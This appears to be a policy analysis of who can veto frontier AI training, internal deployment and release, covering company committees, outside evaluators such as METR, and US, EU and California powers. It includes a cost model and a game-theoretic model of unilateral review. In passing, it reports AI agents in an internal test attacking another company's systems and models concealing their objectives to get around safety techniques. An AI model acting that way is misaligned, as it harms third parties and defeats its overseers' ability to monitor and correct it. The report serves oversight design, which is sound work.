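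Google DeepMind had the clearest rule of the four for stopping a release. Under its September 2025 framework, it can release a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability only after an internal governance body accepts the written case that the model is safe. It also reviews large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, which many frameworks leave out. Co-founder Shane Legg leads the company's AGI Safety Council. The reviewers understand the technology well, but they work for the company they review.

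Microsoft's framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. A release needs a staff recommendation that explains why its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Meta's framework from the same month has senior leaders review the evidence but gives them a firmer rule. They are supposed to stop developing a model if it could uniquely enable a catastrophe and nobody can reduce the risk enough. They may continue developing a somewhat less dangerous model but not release it.

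xAI's framework of August 2025 promises to name an owner for each risk and says the company may temporarily shut down a dangerous system. It describes no committee that has to approve a release. This is almost the reverse of G42's arrangement, which had a committee but no named owners. An owner without a committee at least knows whose job it is to act, but has nobody with equal standing to object if they make a bad decision.

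These documents don't show how often any of the four companies has refused or delayed a model. Google DeepMind's councils may be much stricter in practice than Microsoft's executives, or much less strict. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's committee gives only two numbers, but outsiders know even less about the four companies' reviewers.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic has begun to give embedded evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei promised in September. Johnson names three organisations: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do; SecureBio, which works to prevent biological disasters; and the consulting firm Accenture. Amodei wants a law that would let such evaluators judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that those practices work as described, which an ordinary audit of documents does badly.

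Some evaluators are more independent than others. Accenture has been a business partner of Anthropic since 2025 and sells services based on Anthropic's models. It is large enough not to depend on one partner, but it has more to lose from a report critical of Anthropic than a non-profit with no such business.

Anthropic's policy sets more detailed rules for a related job, the outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and nobody who works on the review may have a close personal relationship with anyone there. At least one reviewer has to see each section of the report without redactions, except those required by law or by Anthropic's legal rights. Reviewers can't publish confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

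They also have to comment on whether Anthropic's redactions are fair and whether any redacted material affects their disagreements with the company. This is a good rule, because readers can't tell from a redacted page whether the company is protecting the public or itself.

However, the reviewers are auditors and have no veto. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. That would help most when their approval is required, because they could read a second opinion before voting.

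METR had this kind of access before Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators. Anthropic shared a complete draft and other internal material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in a later report on sabotage by AI models generally clear. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical, concluding that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

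Part of the problem was a survey in which Anthropic employees described how they used its models. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. Those tools are long out of date, but the finding is a reason to distrust surveys as a measure of research speed. METR could make these criticisms public, but Anthropic did not have to act on them.

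### METR and the August risk report

The next disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under its policy, the company reaches a threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, a gain of 81 times.

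On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had understated the acceleration.

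Five days later, in an amended filing for its IPO, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two positions are closer than they sound, because METR measured well-specified tasks, on which progress is easiest to see, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

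Anthropic may have made this announcement because of METR's assessment, but the company was also about to sell shares and had a legal duty to tell buyers about important risks. Either way, the announcement means that Anthropic's own policy now requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

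Readers can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up their research. That is a reasonable concern, since sharing faster methods could increase the overall danger. But keeping those methods from rivals also helps Anthropic's business, so the public has to rely on METR to judge whether the redactions went too far.

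The episode also shows how errors can be correlated across a company's layers of review. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust all receive the same risk report, so if it understates how fast research is accelerating, they all start from the same mistake. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment, but this should not count as another independent opinion. METR was useful because it did its own analysis of the underlying data.

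### What governments can stop

The American government has no general power to approve frontier models before their release. An executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days, but it does not create a licensing requirement. The government's testers can only advise, because a developer can refuse access or release a model after the government has raised concerns.

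Companies find it hard to refuse a request from the White House because they want government contracts, permits for data centres and a say in future laws. OpenAI slowed the rollout of GPT-5.6 in June after the Trump administration asked it to, although it apparently had no legal duty to do so. Informal pressure can work quickly, but nobody has to publish the reasons for it, and a government could also use it to get a model released sooner or to punish a company it dislikes.

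The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

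These powers can stop a model, but they mostly apply after its release. A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to put a model on the market, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission has not announced any order to withdraw a frontier model, which is unsurprising after four months. The possibility of such an order may still make developers more careful, but there is no good evidence of that yet.

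California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mostly through disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which other regulators can barely see. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

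But the definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that only breaks into another company's computers, like the one in July, might not count unless the agents also deceived their developer in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 lets California punish a company for breaking its own framework, but not block a model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for this law and for the EU's. That makes some of their promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the roughly $117 billion Anthropic expected to keep from its flotation and a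 private share sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Bad publicity and lawsuits are likely to worry the company more.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can stop | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive; the policy doesn't say who appoints the officer | Full risk reports and staff criticism | Training, internal use and release | Probably approved the delays disclosed in November 2026 |
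| Anthropic's board | The Trust elects most directors | Full risk reports, usually after approval | Risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; it can also dismiss the chief executive | No refusal known |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Full risk reports and regular briefings | The same risk reports, but not ordinary releases | Has elected directors; no refusal known |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Mainly briefings from management | Releases; its power over training and internal use is unclear | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 |
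| Reviewers at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | The companies | Internal tests and risk assessments | Release, and in some cases development or internal use | No figures published |
| METR, as an outside reviewer of Anthropic | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval for reviews of risk reports | Internal data and nearly complete reports | Nothing | Disputed the February and August 2026 risk reports |
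| US government testers | The federal government | Models that developers share, for up to 30 days | Nothing under the June 2026 order | OpenAI slowed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request |
| The EU's AI Office | The European Commission | Documents and model access on demand | Sale in the EU | No withdrawal order known |
| California, under SB 53 | Voters elect the attorney general, who enforces the law | Frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Nothing in advance; it can seek fines | No fine known |

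None of the outside bodies can veto a training run or internal deployment before it starts. The EU could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by barring OpenAI from selling a model, because OpenAI was running the agents internally. California might have received a summary of the risks, and an embedded evaluator might have noticed the agents' messages in May. But either would then have had to persuade someone at OpenAI to stop the tests.

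## How would a frontier developer fare if every major step needed committee and board approval?

A developer could let its own committee and board veto training and internal use before they start, a power that outside bodies lack. No frontier developer has worked under such a rule long enough to show the results, but the example of an invented company gives a rough idea of them. The company needs one approval for each large training run, one for internal deployment and one for public release. Its review times, risks and losses are illustrative.

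### Three approvals in every cycle

The effect on the company's output depends on how often it would otherwise release a model. For 2025, one model every 13 weeks, or four a year, would have been a fair guess. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted 24 flagship releases by seven AI companies that year, about one every 15 weeks for each company. That is close to an older estimate of 110 days between major releases, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites. But in the first half of 2026, the seven companies made 23 releases, or about one every eight weeks each.

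Segreto's count comes from a personal newsletter, and people can disagree about which models are flagships. OpenAI's recent pace is a little slower. It released GPT-6 Astra, withheld the next version, and published the safety report for GPT-6.2 just under 11 weeks after Astra's release. Still, eight weeks is a better assumption for 2026 than 13.

| Review | Weeks per release | Releases a year | Releases a year at the older 13-week pace |
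|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 8 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Three approvals of three weeks each, in sequence | 17 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Three approvals alongside the work, adding three days each | 9.3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Full sequence for one release in four, fast route for the rest | 11.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Three-week approvals in sequence would cut the company's output by more than half, while having reviewers work alongside the engineers would cut it by about a seventh.

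These figures assume that the engineers stop while the reviewers work. A real company would start on its next model and could keep releasing 6.5 models a year, each nine weeks late under the full sequence. Its customers would always be a model behind what it could have sold them without the reviews. The reviewers would also have to keep up. If one committee handled all three approvals and worked for three full weeks on each, it would have nine weeks of work for every eight-week cycle, and its backlog would keep growing.

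### When does the review pay for itself?

Reviewing a release is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the loss from the delay:

p · d · L > w · V

Here p is the chance that a release is unsafe, d is the share of unsafe releases that the review stops, and L is the average loss from an unsafe release. The review adds w weeks, each worth V.

Suppose 2 per cent of releases are unsafe and the review stops half of the unsafe ones, or one in every hundred releases. If each week of delay costs $1 billion, a review that adds nine weeks to every release costs $900 billion per hundred releases, so it is worthwhile only if the average unsafe release would do at least $900 billion of harm. For a review that adds 1.3 weeks, the threshold is about $130 billion.

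Most unsafe releases would do far less damage than this. If one unsafe release in a hundred led to a disaster and the others did no harm, the loss from that disaster would have to be a hundred times the average. That is $13 trillion for the faster review and $90 trillion for the slower one, and the second figure is most of the world's annual economic output. However, nobody has measured p or d, and the required loss depends heavily on both. If one release in ten were unsafe, it would fall by four-fifths.

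A developer's weekly revenue is easier to check. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That is just under $1 billion a week. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), or about $1.3 billion a week. By the end of October, its annualised revenue was about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), or nearly $1.6 billion a week.

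So $1 billion is roughly a week's revenue for a leading developer. But a late release loses a company only the revenue the new model would have added, because customers keep paying for the previous one. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $44.5 billion to $50.4 billion in the four weeks around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. If Astra caused the entire rise, having it a week earlier was worth about $0.11 billion. This figure is rough, since TickerTrends' estimate for late November is about $6 billion above the one Forlini reports. GPT-6.2 seems to have added less. OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier, and Forlini reports that the model's poor reception was partly to blame.

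A one-week delay costs far more if it pushes back everything that follows. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, or from about $0.1 billion a week to $1.3 billion. If all that growth had come one week later, Anthropic would have had one more week at the old level and one fewer at the new level, losing about $1.2 billion.

The assumed $1 billion a week is therefore reasonable for a delay that the company never makes up, but about ten times too high for a single late release. At $0.1 billion a week, the nine-week review is worthwhile if the average loss is at least $90 billion, and the 1.3-week review if it is at least $13 billion. A company that uses its total revenue to calculate the cost of every delay will reject worthwhile reviews.

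Wrongful blocks add another term:

p · d · L > w · V + (1 − p) · b · G

Here b is the share of safe releases that the reviewers wrongly block, and G is the loss from each. If b is 5 per cent and customers wait eight weeks for the next model, G is $8 billion at $1 billion a week. The required loss then rises by about $39 billion, from $129 billion to $168 billion for the faster review and from $900 billion to $939 billion for the slower one. If the reviewers can ask for a two-week repair instead of cancelling the release, the increase is about $10 billion. Once a company has made its reviews fast, it gains more from making objections easy to resolve than from shortening the reviews by another day.

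### Losses that fall on other people

A company that follows this rule in its own interest will count only the part of L that it would have to bear. Suppose the average unsafe release does $1 trillion of harm. The faster review prevents an expected loss of $10 billion per release and costs $1.7 billion in delay and wrongful blocks, so it is well worth it for society. But if the company can lose at most $147 billion, about what Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, the review prevents an expected loss to the company of only $1.5 billion. That is less than the review costs, so the company would do better financially by skipping it.

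Insurance usually reduces this problem because insurers charge careless customers more before anything goes wrong. However, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If insurers can't cover the largest losses, they won't charge premiums for that risk.

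Real companies have more at stake than their cash. Shareholders could lose the value of the whole business, employees might leave, and many executives care about the people a disaster would hurt. Delay also harms customers, who often gain more from a model than they pay for it, and a company has no financial reason to count that loss fully. The loss is smaller when the previous model or a rival's model is almost as good. For catastrophic risks, the harm a company can leave to others is probably much larger than the benefit it fails to count, so its own calculation will favour too little review.

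The same reasoning supports giving the veto to people who don't profit from an early release. Even an honest, careful director with a large shareholding can reasonably see a smaller loss than the public would. Liability rules and legal requirements can also bring the company's calculation closer to society's if the penalties are large enough.

### Which steps should go to the board?

The company has to compare the slow sequence with the fast one, not with having no review. The slow sequence takes 7.7 weeks longer. Suppose it stops 50 per cent of unsafe releases and the fast one stops 40 per cent. For an ordinary release with a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, the extra wait is worthwhile only if the average loss from an unsafe release is more than $3.9 trillion. If the chance is 20 per cent, the threshold falls to $390 billion.

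Sending every step to the board would therefore be wasteful, but sending one release in four could make sense if the company can tell which one is dangerous. Good candidates for a board vote are publishing a model's weights, the first model to reach a new level of dangerous ability, and the first use of a model to run research with little supervision. The board doesn't need to vote on updates that engineers can easily undo.

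Someone has to decide which releases are routine, and that person may end up with more power than the board. If the team that wants to launch also chooses the approval route, it has a strong incentive to describe its model as a small improvement. Anthropic's gate for risk reports that rely on marginal risk has a similar weakness. The committee could write the criteria before anyone knows which model they will apply to. It could also review a random sample of fast-route releases afterward and withdraw the route from any team that had misused it.

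Many useful checks don't need to delay a release. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model itself, audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and audits of governance, including who can approve a release and who can override a refusal. Tests of the model cause the most delay because they directly determine whether it can be released, and their results become outdated fastest as people find new ways around its safeguards. Governance changes slowly, so auditors can examine it without holding up any particular release.

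The company could therefore keep each approval short by checking most of its controls beforehand. Directors who already know the monitoring works would only have to ask whether the new model could defeat it. But an annual audit would come only once every six or seven releases, so the company would also need to recheck those controls whenever it changed them.

Training needs a slightly different arrangement, because computers reserved for a large run are expensive to leave idle. Several weeks before the run starts, the board could approve a plan that sets limits on the model's capabilities at each stage. If tests during training showed that the model had exceeded a limit, the engineers would have to pause and return to the committee. Otherwise they could continue without another vote.

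### Who should prepare the evidence?

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that part-time directors who rely on managers' briefings need an independent ally inside the company. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett proposes an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team could tell directors when the company's safety practices didn't work, and employees could report concerns to it. Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture such a team, that it adds friction, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practice.

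Most developers had little of this kind of oversight in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, zero for internal audit. The scores cover only the written frameworks, so some companies may have had auditors they didn't mention. Ten of the twelve did at least half of what the assessors wanted in describing how they decide whether to go ahead. Companies apparently found it easier to describe how they make a decision than to pay someone independent to check its basis.

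Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team that combines a chief audit executive on staff with outside specialists. The company could give the executive access to its most sensitive information and give outsiders only what they need for a particular test. In the invented company, this team would receive raw test results when managers do and could rerun any test. Employing twenty people at $1 million each per year would cost less than four hours of revenue at $1 billion a week. Finding twenty people who understand the models and don't hope to join the team they are checking would be harder than paying them.

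An ethics board or audit team can also cause diffusion of responsibility. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier consider this especially dangerous if the board has time for only a quick check. The invented company could reduce this risk by requiring its engineers to submit their own signed assessment before they see the auditors' results. Any difference between the two would also give the directors something specific to ask about.

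An ethics board outside the company would be more independent than a team of employees. It could bind the company by contract, whereas managers or directors can disband an internal board at any time. But it would usually learn about problems more slowly, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give up that much control. One external board could serve several developers and learn from all of them, but those developers would then be more likely to make the same mistakes.

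Two early attempts failed for more basic reasons. Google closed its outside advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an ethics board that met officially only twice a year. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations embarrassed Axon, but if the company had needed the board's approval, the board would have considered the plan before it was announced.

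Even a contract can't physically stop a release. As Schuett and colleagues note, a company that ignores a binding decision faces at worst a claim for breach of contract, which may be much smaller than the profit from going ahead. A technical lock would be stronger. Nobody could release a new model to the public until a committee member entered a separate digital key. Engineers would still need a way to switch off a dangerous model without that key.

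### Does silence mean stop or go?

If the committee doesn't answer in time, letting the release go ahead protects the company from a lazy or overloaded committee, but it also turns a missed meeting into an approval. Making the release wait protects the public from that mistake, but it lets anyone who dislikes a project easily delay it without giving reasons.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a committee may be unable to act if its rules require too many members to attend or agree. Suppose a committee has five members, and each can join a meeting at a day's notice 80 per cent of the time. If all five must attend, the committee can meet only 33 per cent of the time. Requiring four raises this to 74 per cent, and requiring three raises it to 94 per cent. Requiring all five causes many unnecessary delays if the company must wait for the committee's approval. If the company may proceed when the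 committee doesn't respond, the rule instead weakens oversight, because two-thirds of urgent cases go ahead without discussion.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, shows how slow an ordinary timetable can be. Its rules require at least eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting, and a frontier developer's average release cycle is also eight weeks. Remote meetings require only two days' notice, or less in an emergency.

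The hypothetical company would do best with different defaults for reversible and irreversible steps. An irreversible step should wait for explicit approval. If the committee misses its deadline, the request could go to the chair and then to the full board, with an explanation of the delay. This puts some pressure on the committee to decide, but a missed deadline never counts as approval. A reversible update could go ahead if the committee doesn't respond within three days, as long as a member can still stop it later. Drug reviewers' behaviour near their deadlines is a good reason not to approve dangerous steps automatically.

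Emergency repairs need a separate rule. If attackers find a way around a model's filters and the repair needs three consecutive approvals of three days each, the attackers have nine more days to use it. The engineer on duty should be able to restrict the model or install a repair at once and explain it to the committee afterwards. Restoring full access, or adding a new ability along with the repair, should still require the normal approvals.

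People may start calling ordinary changes emergencies to avoid the approval process. The company can limit this by making each emergency change expire after, say, two weeks unless the committee confirms it, and by counting how often each team uses the exception. It should also run drills, which are an easy way to check whether three committee members answer the phone at night. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* praised the chip-maker Nvidia for committing to regular safety drills.

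### Who owns the final decision?

The hypothetical company could make each party responsible for one part of the decision. The chief executive proposes a release and is responsible for its consequences. A safety officer with no responsibility for the schedule signs a statement that the model meets the standard. The committee is responsible for accepting or refusing that statement. If the model later causes harm, investigators can ask the executive why she proposed the release, the officer what he tested, and the committee how it checked his statement.

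In 2025, few developers had written rules requiring committee and board approval for every major step. Naver, a South Korean internet company, said that its board or risk management committee made the final decisions. OpenAI's framework let the company's leaders decide without its internal safety advisers. This flexibility is useful when an adviser is unavailable, but it also lets an executive in a hurry skip the people most likely to object without breaking the rules.

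The full board may sometimes need to overrule its committee, for example if withholding a security tool would leave hospitals exposed. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors could override an ethics board by the same majority that it reached. This gives a nearly unanimous refusal more weight than a narrow one. Suppose a committee of four refuses a release by three votes to one, and all four also sit on a board of eight. The board would need 75 per cent, or six votes, to override the refusal, but only five directors did not vote to refuse, so at least one of the three objectors would have to change their mind.

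The company should also keep written reasons for any override and show them to its outside reviewers. Without that record, directors could later claim that the committee had never strongly objected. The company shouldn't be able to remove committee members for a decision it dislikes. Schuett and colleagues recommend allowing removal only for specific reasons, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and only by a special majority.

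These rules can't protect the committee from people who can rewrite them, since those people can eventually remove its veto. After reading Anthropic's share-sale documents, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the committee will most often face pressure to launch a particular model, and if rewriting the rules takes months and has to be public, it is a poor way to get that model out before the end of the quarter.

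### If AI speeds up the research

Approval delays would reduce the number of releases by a larger share if AI made research faster. If development took four weeks instead of eight, the nine days added by the three fast approvals would reduce releases by 24 per cent rather than 14 per cent. Three approvals of three weeks each, held in sequence, would cut the company from 13 releases a year to four. If progress were twice as fast throughout the period, as much progress would occur during nine weeks of review as used to occur in 18.

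A company can't conclude that it should review less just because each week of delay matters more, since the mistakes it catches in that week may matter more too. If a week becomes twice as valuable, the loss needed to justify the fast route rises from $129 billion to $257 billion. But if rapid change also doubles the chance that a release is unsafe, from 2 to 4 per cent, the required loss falls back to $129 billion.

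Reviewers may also catch fewer unsafe releases, which is more worrying. According to Nolan, Anthropic's filing says that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. The company also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. If a review stopped a quarter of unsafe releases instead of half, an unsafe release would have to cause twice the loss to justify the review, even if the review took no longer. Committees could use AI to read more evidence in the same time, but a model from the same company might share the blind spots of the model under review.

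The committee's information could also become outdated during the review. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 2 November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for research accelerated by AI. Eight days later, the company said it had met the threshold. A three-week review that began at the start of November would have ended with the company in a different risk category. To deal with this, reviewers can follow the tests as they run and set gates at fixed amounts of progress instead of fixed dates, because if research becomes twice as fast, a committee that meets every three months has twice as much change to consider each time.

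Faster research would also make internal deployment the most important of the three gates. While the committee considers a public release, the company can use the new model to help build the next one, so a late release reduces revenue but may barely slow progress. Delaying internal use holds back later models too, so developers will resist that delay more than any other. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

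The invented company could still let a few researchers use the model in a restricted environment from the first day, while the committee decides whether the model may change the company's code, train other models or work unsupervised. The researchers would work somewhat more slowly, but the committee would learn how the model behaves in real work before letting it help build its successor.

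## Can one company keep independent approval if its rivals do not?

A developer that lets a committee stop its work may lose customers to rivals that have no such committee. Every company can therefore give this reason for not being the first to set one up, even if all would be better off under a common rule.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI companies, each worth 10 points, decide separately whether to submit their models to independent review. A company that does so loses 1 point from the delay, and if its rival skips review, customers worth another 3 points move to the rival. Skipping review also raises the risk of a serious accident that would turn voters and lawmakers against the whole industry. Because of this risk, each company loses 2 points on average for every company that skips review.

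| | B reviews | B doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | A 9, B 9 | A 4, B 11 |
| A doesn't review | A 11, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 9 points if both review and 6 if neither does. But A gains 2 points by skipping the review whatever B does, getting 11 instead of 9 if B reviews and 6 instead of 4 if B doesn't. B has the same incentive, so neither reviews.

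A company will review without waiting for its rival only if

r > c + s

Here r is the company's own expected loss from skipping the review, c is the cost of the delay, and s is the value of the customers it would lose. In the example, r is 2 and c + s is 4. As before, r doesn't include harm to the public.

A faster review can change the result without any agreement between the companies. If reviewers work alongside the engineers, c might fall to 0.3 and s to 1, and each company would then do better by reviewing, whatever the other did. A developer may be able to accept a nine-day delay even if its rivals don't review, but a nine-week delay only if they accept it too.

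Outsiders can change the result too. Hospitals and banks might refuse to buy a model that no independent body has checked, which would reduce s. Insurers could charge careless companies more, courts could award damages against them, and the companies' best engineers could leave. Any combination of these is enough if it takes away more than 2 points from a company that skips the review.

Some penalties depend on what the rival does. For example, when judges decide whether a company was careless, they often consider what others in its industry do. Suppose a company that skips the review expects to pay 3 points in damages, but only if its rival reviews. If B reviews, A now gets 9 points by reviewing and 8 by skipping, but if B skips, A still gets 4 by reviewing and 6 by skipping. Both companies might review or both might skip, because in either case neither would gain by changing its decision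 alone. A expects to do better by reviewing if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to review.

In that situation, reliable information about the rival may be all a company needs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) treats embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites experiments in which players contribute to a shared fund to avoid a climate disaster. Contributions collapse when players don't know where the danger threshold lies, even among those who want to cooperate. AI developers don't know their threshold either.

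Companies also compete repeatedly, so each can punish the other for cheating. A company that skips one review gains 2 points, but if its rival then stops reviewing for good, both lose 3 points in every later round. A company gains nothing overall by cheating if it values the next round at least 40 per cent as much as the current one. Rapid AI progress makes this cooperation more fragile, because a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

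### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Anthropic's safety framework used to promise that the company would pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Mengesha notes that the promise already had an exception, which let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them.

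The decision fits the reason Anthropic gives for existing. Lawfare quotes the company describing itself as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. A developer that believes this will think that pausing alone for long would hand the technology to someone worse. But any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and most companies probably do.

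According to *What's Happening Now*, the new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but constrains it much less than the old one. Matching can give rivals a reason to take part. In the game, B can skip the review and collect 11 points if A promises to review whatever B does, but B has a reason to review if A promises to do so only when B does. But companies can also match each other's carelessness, and if they all wait to see what the others do, none of them has to start.

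On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

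Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training and paused releases. It slowed down even after giving up its promise to do so, which suggests that the February decision did not end its caution. But Amodei described the new voluntary steps as experiments, and the company can end them at any time. Neither rivals nor the public can rely on them, so the steps do little to convince another developer that it could safely slow down too.

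### What does caution cost?

OpenAI said its September training pause came "at a real competitive cost". Not all of its rivals had slowed down with it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that when OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. OpenAI was then in roughly the position of the company that reviews alone.

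It is hard to say how much the pause cost OpenAI. Its revenue stalled in the autumn, but GPT-6.2's poor reception was part of the reason. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). If it could use some of the idle training computers to serve customers, it may have lost less than it would have by pausing at another time.

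Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delays, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). This suggests that investors did not think a six-week delay would decide the race. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may have welcomed the prospect of laws that Anthropic could follow more easily than its competitors.

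In September, Altman told staff and the public that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have drawbacks but was worth it to keep people confident in American AI companies (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). That confidence benefits every developer, including those that do nothing to earn it.

### Does good practice spread by example?

Amodei thinks a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour without any law, in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In the game, this adds a penalty for skipping the review, because a careless company loses staff.

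Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits value. His more serious objection is that rivals may copy Anthropic's pace along with its safety practices, which he thinks is a bad trade if even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

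Safety practices that demand little of a company seem to spread much more easily than those that demand a lot. Anthropic published an early safety framework in 2023, and by the end of 2025 at least eleven other companies had one. But outside assessors gave all twelve low scores, so companies had adopted written frameworks more readily than the discipline to go with them. The use of embedded evaluators, who add little delay to a release and can't veto it, spread quickly in 2026 with encouragement from a White House accord. No developer has yet given outsiders a veto over training in response to a rival doing so.

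One company's example can therefore help spread audits and fast internal reviews, but it probably won't persuade another company to accept long delays while its rivals carry on.

### Three proposals to slow everyone

A law that binds both companies in the game raises each one's score from 6 to 9. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule it won't follow alone. Three recent proposals try to create such a rule, or the tools to enforce one.

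In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. By November, he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use too, which no outside body can do today.

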